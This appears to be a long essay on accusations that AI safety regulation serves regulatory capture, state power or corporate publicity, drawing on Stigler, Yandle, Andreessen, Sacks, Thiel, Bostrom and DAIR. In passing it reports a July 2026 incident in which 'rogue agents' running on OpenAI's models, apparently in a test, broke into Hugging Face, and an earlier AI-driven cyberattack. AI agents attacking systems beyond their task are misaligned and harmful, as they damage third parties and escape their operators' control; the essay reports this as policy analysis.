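The main source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He knew that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurt the industries they govern, but he considered these exceptions.

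A government can help an industry by paying it, keeping out new rivals, holding back substitute products or fixing prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, because newcomers could otherwise claim a share of any subsidy. This was his explanation for the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. Refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

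Stigler's most detailed case concerns trucks, which began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited their weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing 48 states, Stigler found looser limits on four-wheel trucks where farms had many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, and where the roads were better. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits. The first two reflect the interests of farmers and railroads, but the third reflects the public's interest in protecting its highways, so private interests did not fully explain the limits even in this case.

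Voters put up with such rules because each loses little. The oil quotas cost each of about 200 million Americans roughly $25 a year, while a refiner had a great deal at stake. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organize more easily than large ones.

Economists now use "regulatory capture" to mean regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A second essay in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a less absolute version by Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, in which rules that improve health or safety on balance can still favor large firms.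 An established drug maker, for example, can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective more easily than a small innovator can. Peltzman's version is more useful for AI regulation because it applies even if the danger is real.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. When he joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected industry to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but found that some companies were afraid he would succeed. He compared them to the bootleggers who supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the same laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban. The bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close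 for the day.

The bootleggers and the Baptists do not have to conspire or even meet, and the Baptists may be completely right about alcohol. Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes and lasts, but not whether it is a good rule.

### Andreessen's argument of 2023

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory to AI in June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) describes the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and protected it from start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

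Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to end the problem of banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and grew much larger. Peltzman thinks the costs of complying drove many small banks out of business. Neither point shows whether the surviving banks are safer, which was the law's purpose.

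A month later, Andreessen was more explicit about the mechanism on his firm's podcast. He said that big companies want a barrier that forces anyone in the AI business to hire "fleets of lawyers" and work through compliance checklists (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). His firm declined to say which companies he meant.

Andreessen also counts some of the Baptists as bootleggers because universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to work on AI risk. That standard would make almost any professional suspect, including investors in AI start-ups such as Andreessen. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated Andreessen's essay, pointed out that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds. Andreessen was also on the board of Meta, which was then giving its Llama models away. He did write that questioning people's motives was not enough, and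 he went on to dispute the danger itself.

Yandle later examined Altman's proposal himself in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, writing that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" but that it also shows "his hand as a potential bootlegger". In the original story the moralists and the profiteers are different people, but an AI executive can be both. A company that helps to set the standards gets a head start in meeting them. Yandle was also uneasy about "sandboxes", programs in which developers test new systems under regulators' supervision, because they might let competitors learn about one another's products and start behaving like a cartel.

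The charge is hardest to answer when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. In an analysis, the R Street Institute grants that many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere and that companies may share their concerns, but it expects the leading companies to benefit anyway. Legislators who do not understand a complicated technology depend on the industry's experts to write definitions. The largest companies already have lobbyists, while entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company have no one to represent them. A bill can therefore come to favor the incumbents through many small choices that each seem reasonable.

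### Start-ups and the cost of compliance

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House "AI czar" in 2025, directed this suspicion at Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said on a podcast in May 2025 that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Anthropic was exaggerating it and that there was "an agenda here".

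In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied a day later that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

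The background was California's SB 53, which requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, while OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This split fits poorly with the simplest version of Stigler's theory, in which the industry as a whole wants the rule. A single company might still benefit if it already did what the law required and its rivals did not. Clark answered that simple rules could help "the entire ecosystem" if they had thresholds to protect start-ups.

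Suppose a rule costs each developer it covers $10 million a year in audits, reports and lawyers, whatever the developer's size. The table uses invented figures to compare applying the rule to everyone with exempting companies whose revenue is below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
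| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company pays 2,500 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest, and probably closes or never opens. If the largest company keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, it recovers its $10 million once the rule prevents it from losing $50 million in sales, or 0.1% of its revenue, to competitors. A leading company might therefore gain even from a rule that only slightly weakened competition.

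The exemption spares the start-up, but the burden then falls most heavily on companies just above the threshold. A company with $500 million in revenue spends 100 times as large a share of it on compliance as the giant does. If its profit margin is 10%, compliance takes a fifth of its profit, or $10 million. A company just below the threshold would need about $100 million in additional sales to recover that cost after crossing it. Some companies might stop growing to stay below the threshold, or sell themselves to a larger company.

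Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 has an exemption of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A new laboratory with no revenue and a very large research budget would be covered, but $10 million would be less than 1% of that budget. Critics can fairly object that exemptions may shrink. Anthropic wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually based on capability instead of computing power, because dangerous models will probably take less computing power to train. Smaller developers could then fall under the rules.

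An exemption for start-ups does not prove that the sponsor's motives are good. Stigler expected small firms to have more influence over a regulated industry than over an unregulated one, because they have votes and legislators who represent them. When the government first divided up the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. The exemption for start-ups may likewise be a concession needed to pass a law that the leading companies want for other reasons.

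The table also cannot show whether a rule is worth having. Suppose a rule costs five companies $10 million each a year and lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000. Together the companies spend $50 million a year, and the public avoids an average of $100 million a year in damage. The rule is then worth its cost even if the largest company privately hopes it will hurt a rival.

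Sacks has also complained about delay, which an exemption from paperwork would not prevent for a company above the threshold. In August 2026 he attacked a plan, which he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker reports that he called it a "DMV for AI" because he expected new models to wait in line for tests, as drivers do at the motor vehicle office. Waiting hurts a company with one product more than one that can keep selling last year's model. How much this matters depends on how long the tests take and whether the agency has enough staff to test several models at once.

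### Sacks's challenge to slow down

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told him to proceed. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote on 13 September, in a post that Townhall (2026) quotes at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and that they themselves said their lead was growing. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he wrote, the two companies could slow down. He told them to stop pretending that they needed permission, a suspension of antitrust law or an approval process that would replace product liability. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

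This is a better argument than the complaint about start-ups, because it compares what the companies say with what they could do now. Someone who believes a product may kill everyone has a reason to stop making it, whether or not the law requires them to stop. Sacks told CBS News the next day, "If you can't control it, then don't do it," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

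The obvious reply is that a company that stops cannot make its rivals stop too. Sacks's description of a duopoly also became less accurate within weeks. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last of them leads one ranking of coding agents. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped in September, Google might now be alone in the lead. Sacks accepts this reasoning about countries. In the same CBS interview, he warned that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development.

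He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build ...", but such an agreement could also violate the Sherman Antitrust Act.

A request for a binding rule is weak evidence of motive because sincere companies and would-be cartels have the same reason to make it. Suppose two companies would each rather slow down together than race, but each would do best by racing while the other slowed down. Neither can trust the other, so both want somebody to enforce the slowdown, whether they fear a disaster or are tired of spending money on competition.

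The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* takes the second view, arguing that the companies lose money because each must keep paying for larger training runs, and that pacing would let them cut this spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. In the earlier example, a 90-day waiting period with no overlapping work reduced model generations from 3.0 to 1.7 a year. If each generation costs $5 billion to develop, an invented figure, a company would save about $6.5 billion a year, or 650 times the compliance cost in the table.

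The article cites precedents from American history. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations to keep prices high, and limited his plan to firms with at least 50 employees. Railroads lobbied to have their rates published, which made it easy to see when a cartel member was secretly giving discounts. The writer thinks Amodei's inspections would expose cheating in the same way. But negotiators of arms treaties also want inspections to catch cheaters, so wanting them doesn't show what an agreement is for.

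The terms of a proposal are more informative. Swope's associations and the railroads wanted to keep prices up. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could keep selling a new model that had passed its tests, so customers would lose some future improvement but not immediately face a shortage. The complaint about liability is weaker against his November plan, which would keep the existing system of civil liability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

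Anthropic has also done part of what Sacks asked. It has delayed its next model, put general releases of new frontier models on hold, and moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It is still asking for a law. It is unclear what Sacks should conclude from this, because his post also gives a selfish reason for slowing down. He wrote that a company whose product causes a damaging cyberattack faces enormous liability and that customers prefer reliable models, so trading some power for predictability is "simply good business". He promised the companies goodwill if they slowed down, but by his reasoning neither slowing down nor refusing to would show that they were really afraid.

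The reporter Albergotti (2025), after years of "weighing corporate BS", wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical because, in his view, it makes building dangerous AI look acceptable.

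### Who would inspect the companies

Sacks also wrote that METR, the research group that Amodei has suggested as an embedded evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative describes the alleged ties. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding has come from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

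Hot Air goes further, claiming that the whole network of safety institutions depends on Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Erick Erickson writes in Townhall that people who own part of Anthropic also pay for the campaign to regulate it. He discloses that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, which does not make its claims more reliable. A shared donor or a marriage is a reason to look for bias, but it does not show that anyone has changed a finding.

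If the ties did matter, an evaluator might go easy on a friendly company and pass a dangerous model. It might be stricter with that company's competitors, or define a dangerous capability in terms that suited the friendly company's existing tests. An evaluator with an employee's access could learn a competitor's research methods, and might later take a job where those methods were useful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, fears that the incumbents will write the rules and then keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker.

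A law could address much of the problem of evaluators' conflicts of interest. It could bar evaluators from inspecting a company that shares a major funder with them or competes with a company their donors own. It could also assign evaluators at random, require a second opinion before a regulator blocks a model, and bar evaluators for some years from joining a competitor of a company they have inspected. But these restrictions would shrink an already small supply of qualified people, since those who can find hidden flaws in frontier models have often worked with the people who build them.

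Without a law, the companies choose and may pay their own inspectors. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An inspector that earns an average of $200 million a year from a client has a more direct reason to please it than a nonprofit that shares one of its donors. The objection to METR is therefore a good argument for replacing the present arrangement with a regulator that appoints and pays the evaluators.

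### Why open-weight developers may be hit hardest

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without paying its developer for each use, which limits what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge for comparable models. Stigler wrote that butter producers wish to suppress margarine, a substitute for their product. The American Conservative suspects that open models are the real target of Amodei's plan, though he doesn't mention them.

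Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in November 2025. Anthropic had just described a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, and Senator Chris Murphy had reacted with alarm. According to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*, LeCun told Murphy that he was falling for the stories of people who wanted regulatory capture. LeCun believed they were frightening the public to restrict open models. He had an interest too, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on such models.

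A law may require things that no developer can do once a model's weights are public, such as suspending a dangerous user or watching for misuse on other people's computers. For open developers, this is a harder problem than the cost of an audit. A small group that publishes its weights may have little revenue to pay an auditor, but it would often fall below the proposed thresholds. Meta is far above them and could easily afford an audit.

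Tests would also affect open and closed models differently. A closed model capable of giving instructions for making a pathogen might pass because its developer filters the answers and can ban users who try to evade the filter. An open model's weights are public, and people who have them can remove its refusals through further training, so a careful evaluator would have to assess it as though it had no safeguards. An open model could therefore be kept off the market while an equally capable closed model was approved.

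Amodei's waiting period would also create a problem for open developers. If one published its model's weights on the first day, other laboratories could immediately use the model to build their own next one. To prevent this, the regulator would have to delay publication by the full 60 to 90 days or more, while closed competitors were already selling to the same customers.

These burdens follow from a real difference, since nobody can recall a published model. Someone who cared only about safety might propose the same rules as someone who wanted to get rid of cheap competition. The details of the rules would help to tell these motives apart. A ban on publishing any model above a certain size would protect closed companies even from harmless competitors, while a rule that held back only models that failed a test would be easier to defend. A consistent law would also make closed developers guard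 their weights, since a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one. According to Hot Air, Amodei's plan includes having testers try to break through that protection.

A law restricting open models could also hinder their defensive uses. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the intruding agents had done, but the safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered this, according to The American Conservative. The company instead used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. A law that restricted only open models would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running on OpenAI's closed models, and it might have made the investigation harder.

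## The charge that regulation extends state power

Many critics who distrust Anthropic and OpenAI distrust their would-be regulators more. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam thinks the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but does not explain how to keep the officials who could shut it down trustworthy. Libertarians and many conservatives fear that a government determined to prevent a singularity would spy on its citizens, censor research and hand power to a world authority.

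Some of these critics claim that officials want such powers for other ends and use the danger as an excuse. This charge of pretext requires evidence about particular officials. Others claim only that somebody could abuse the powers. This can be true even if every sponsor of the law is sincere, because later officials will inherit the powers.

### Thiel's one-world state

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has developed the fear of a world authority furthest. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times, he said that people who discuss existential risks should also consider "another type of a bad singularity", a totalitarian world state, as d'Ancona reports in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*. He thinks world government is the default political answer to fears of extinction.

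Later that year Thiel gave four lectures about the Antichrist, the tyrant who rules the world before its end in Christian prophecy. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes his prediction that this ruler will gain power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and promising peace and safety. Thiel thinks frightened people will accept almost any settlement. "You don't think too hard about the details of the peace", he said, according to Arc. He sees the beginnings of a world state in tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance, which have made it hard to hide money. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they want a world government to stop science.

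Thiel has reason to fear the scope of the MIRI treaty. Its drafters argue that a halt must cover every country, so a researcher who objected to the rules could not move to a country without them.

The history of nuclear arms control makes Thiel's scenario look less likely, though. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel equated the slogan "one world or none" with a choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon, according to The Singju Post. Atomic scientists had used the slogan as a book title in 1946, when fear of nuclear war was intense and prominent people were calling for world government. Governments rejected the Baruch Plan and later settled for narrower treaties and inspections. This precedent doesn't rule out Thiel's scenario, because an AI ban would need fuller participation than those treaties have achieved.

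His argument also doesn't require today's campaigners to be lying about their motives. In June 2026, for example, he accused Pope Leo XIV of being a "Chinese communist agent", though an inadvertent one, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

Thiel has interests of his own. Fortune (2026) remarks that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful. The suggestion matters because such technology could give governments the power to watch people without any AI safety law.

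### Andreessen's meetings

Marc Andreessen says Biden officials told him about their plans directly in a series of meetings in spring 2024. Late that year he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that they had wanted "full government control" of AI through a few large companies, according to Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. In another interview, which PJ Media quotes, he said they had told him not to fund AI start-ups and, in his paraphrase, had promised to wrap the chosen companies in "a government cocoon". He also said that when he objected that universities everywhere were teaching the mathematics of AI, officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

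This is one participant's account of private conversations. TechCrunch (2024) reported it without knowing whom Andreessen had met or how they would remember the discussion. He and his business partner had earlier named three officials they had met: Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the list, but the list does not show that any of the three made the remarks. Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the few favored companies, disputed the account, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*.

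The administration's public policy was much milder. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report to the government but not to get licenses. In July 2024, a few months after the meetings Andreessen described, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Officials may have said something harsher in private.

According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), David Sacks endorsed Andreessen's story in March 2026 with the word "True" and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. The staff's later jobs may indicate their sympathies, but they don't establish what anyone said in 2024.

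If Andreessen's account is accurate, he heard officials say openly that they wanted control. To show that the danger was a pretext, he would also need evidence that they did not believe in it. His account is more useful as a warning about how far officials might go. The next administration, which he had supported, used an export law to temporarily block two of Anthropic's models.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

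Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most explicit argument for the powers that Thiel fears. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

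Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom considers this lucky, since physicists could not have known it before doing the research.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of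 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. To keep the expected loss below one city, the police would have to stop about 99.99%. Arresting people afterward would be useless, so Bostrom concludes that states would have to watch everybody closely enough to interrupt preparations for an attack.

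Nick Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI software alerts an officer to suspicious movements. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Some states might refuse to install it because they value privacy, so a global authority would need the power to compel them.

Bostrom does not recommend building this. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether greater surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He argues only for the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and suggests starting with narrow measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. He also shares a worry with Thiel,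 warning that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it "could be game over for political progress".

These limits are less reassuring because Bostrom argues that the surveillance system might have to exist before a danger appears, since there might be only hours or days of warning. He acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to activate it. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

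Frontier AI does not yet fit the example of the easy bomb, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips. That could change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, their limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to drop below a single chip to give the same protection. After ten years, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take

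10^25 / 3^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 operations,

which one H100 could perform in about five days.

Scher and colleagues do not know whether governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to do so. They therefore want to forbid the research that makes training cheaper, censoring a small field to avoid monitoring everyone. Critics who oppose both the censorship and the monitoring have to show that the danger is smaller than Scher and colleagues believe, or that society could defend itself by other means.

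### Chips, sites and scientists

Few individuals own 16 H100s, so the draft treaty's chip tracking would mostly affect companies, universities and governments. But once these owners had moved their chips to monitored sites, whoever controlled the sites could decide who could use the chips. A government might deny computing capacity to an opposition party or a newspaper. The tamper-resistant devices that Scher and colleagues hope to develop could make this easier if officials could use them to switch chips off remotely.

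Site inspections could threaten customers' privacy, since an inspector who checks what a model is doing may be able to read what people ask it. American companies could at least demand a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need one if the owner refuses to let them in, although they do not have to suspect a particular violation. Courts make exceptions for closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers, and might treat AI developers the same way.

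Interviews with researchers would be more intrusive, even if they involved only tens of thousands of specialists. Nuclear policy shows that officials can use a security system against people who disagree with them, even when the danger is real and secrecy has a legitimate purpose. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and had later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

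### Research as speech

A ban on publishing research would face the greatest legal obstacle in the United States. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that block publication in advance.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he objected to "the power of a few designated 'experts' to declare some topics off-limits". The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out.

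Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, but one against the government could contribute to nuclear annihilation. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a local newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

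A government that wanted to stop an AI paper could cite Warren's decision, which shows that a judge may forbid publication to prevent a catastrophe. But it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no higher court endorsed it. Warren also relied on a statute about nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. The government would usually find it harder to prove that an AI paper would lead to disaster. Warren could identify the weapon that the information would help to build, while a method for training models more cheaply might contribute to a medical tool, a chatbot or eventually a superintelligence.

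In the other dispute, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export license, and he sued in 1995. The following year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

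The government moved encryption to Commerce Department rules, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against them two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications could remain undecided indefinitely, and applicants could not get proper judicial review. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they could, and the litigation ended in 2003 without a final appellate decision. The opinion is therefore not a binding precedent, although another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

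A researcher who wanted to publish a training method as a paper or source code could use the same reasoning. A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights would have a weaker case, because the Ninth Circuit panel stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a trillion weights that way. The panel left open whether machine-readable object code deserves the same protection. Neither argument would give a company the right to carry out a large training run, so a FLOP threshold would probably be much easier to defend than a ban on papers.

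A treaty would not remove these limits. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution, and American courts have since accepted that principle. This is some protection against Thiel's world authority, but only for people in countries whose courts can overrule the government.

The law may matter less than the ease of copying. The injunction against *The Progressive* delayed the article by about six months and drew attention to it. Bostrom himself calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because others can rediscover what the censor has hidden.

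### Existing bans and the concentration of power

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this charge in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have banned chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The ban they want would also forbid governments to build a superintelligence.

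This is a good answer to the claim that a ban must end in tyranny, but it is less convincing as a promise that little would change. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for nerve gas, while millions of people use AI and would benefit from better versions. The comparison with nuclear weapons also depends on training remaining expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if research continues, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years, and enforcement would then be far more invasive.

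Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse central control of computing, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might control the most powerful technology in the world. Thiel's own writing supports their argument. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things, he and Sam Wolfe say it is hard to imagine any nation conquering the planet without advanced technology, such as the submarines and planes in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*.

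The risk of a few people controlling a superintelligence is serious, but it arises only if developers solve alignment, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely to happen in time. Their treaty might prevent that kind of dictatorship while doing little about existing ones, because it would leave today's models in use. A police state could keep using them to search messages and camera footage, and China's government would have one of the first two seats on the council that runs the agreement.

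### Limiting the powers

Scher and colleagues mention narrow legal authority, control by several countries and transparency as safeguards. Lawmakers could add an expiry date, so that the powers end unless Congress votes to renew them. The history of section 215 of the Patriot Act suggests that a date alone is not enough, because legislators can judge whether to renew a power only if they know how officials have used it. Congress passed the section in 2001 for investigations of terrorism and espionage, with an expiry date at the end of 2005, and then renewed it repeatedly. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, most of whom learned of this only through a leak in 2013. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the section had never authorized the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

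Judicial review can fail for a similar reason. A special court approved the phone-records program after hearing only from the government. An AI law could give the affected company or researcher a hearing, set a short deadline for a decision and make the government prove its case. These rules would also address the Ninth Circuit's main objections in Bernstein's case. In an emergency, an order could take effect at once and expire within days unless a judge confirmed it.

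Engineers could reduce what inspectors need to see. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before a surveillance system operates, and each official receives only the information needed for a particular decision. For example, a data center could divide its computing records into small segments and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so that nobody could later alter the records undetected. Inspectors would choose some of the recorded computations at random and rerun them on a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match and whether the work was permitted.

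If a fraction f of the segments contains forbidden work and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they miss all of it is about

(1 − f)^n.

If 1% of a data center's 100,000 segments are forbidden, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of catching the violation while examining only 0.3% of the records. The method assumes that the records cover every chip, and engineers would still have to make the sealed machine trustworthy to both sides. It would not protect the scientists whom inspectors want to interview, because inspectors cannot sample a person's ideas without asking about them.

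## The charge that talk of catastrophe serves publicity and hides present harms

People who fear the power of the state usually want fewer rules for AI companies. Many scholars who study AI's effects on society want more rules, but they too distrust warnings about superintelligence. They say these warnings advertise the companies' products and present the companies as the natural guardians of a dangerous technology. In their view, the warnings also distract from discrimination, surveillance, poor working conditions and the market power of a few firms.

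### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the paper. In March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause, they and their colleagues replied in a statement for DAIR (2023). They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, they wrote, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for their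 products' outputs.

They also disliked the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", because "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why the wording matters. It is accurate to say that "rogue agents" carried out the attack, and also that OpenAI's test broke into another company. The first description may lead readers to blame the software. The second is more useful to a court because it leads readers to ask what OpenAI did wrong.

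Gebru has since become more suspicious of the companies' motives. In an interview published in November, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she described what she takes to be a coded message: AI will bring utopia if "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control it, and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the louder warnings with the stock offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defense contracts they wanted. She also said that the companies were using the danger as an excuse not to go public. If the warnings can serve either purpose, neither a stock offering nor the lack of one can count against her theory.

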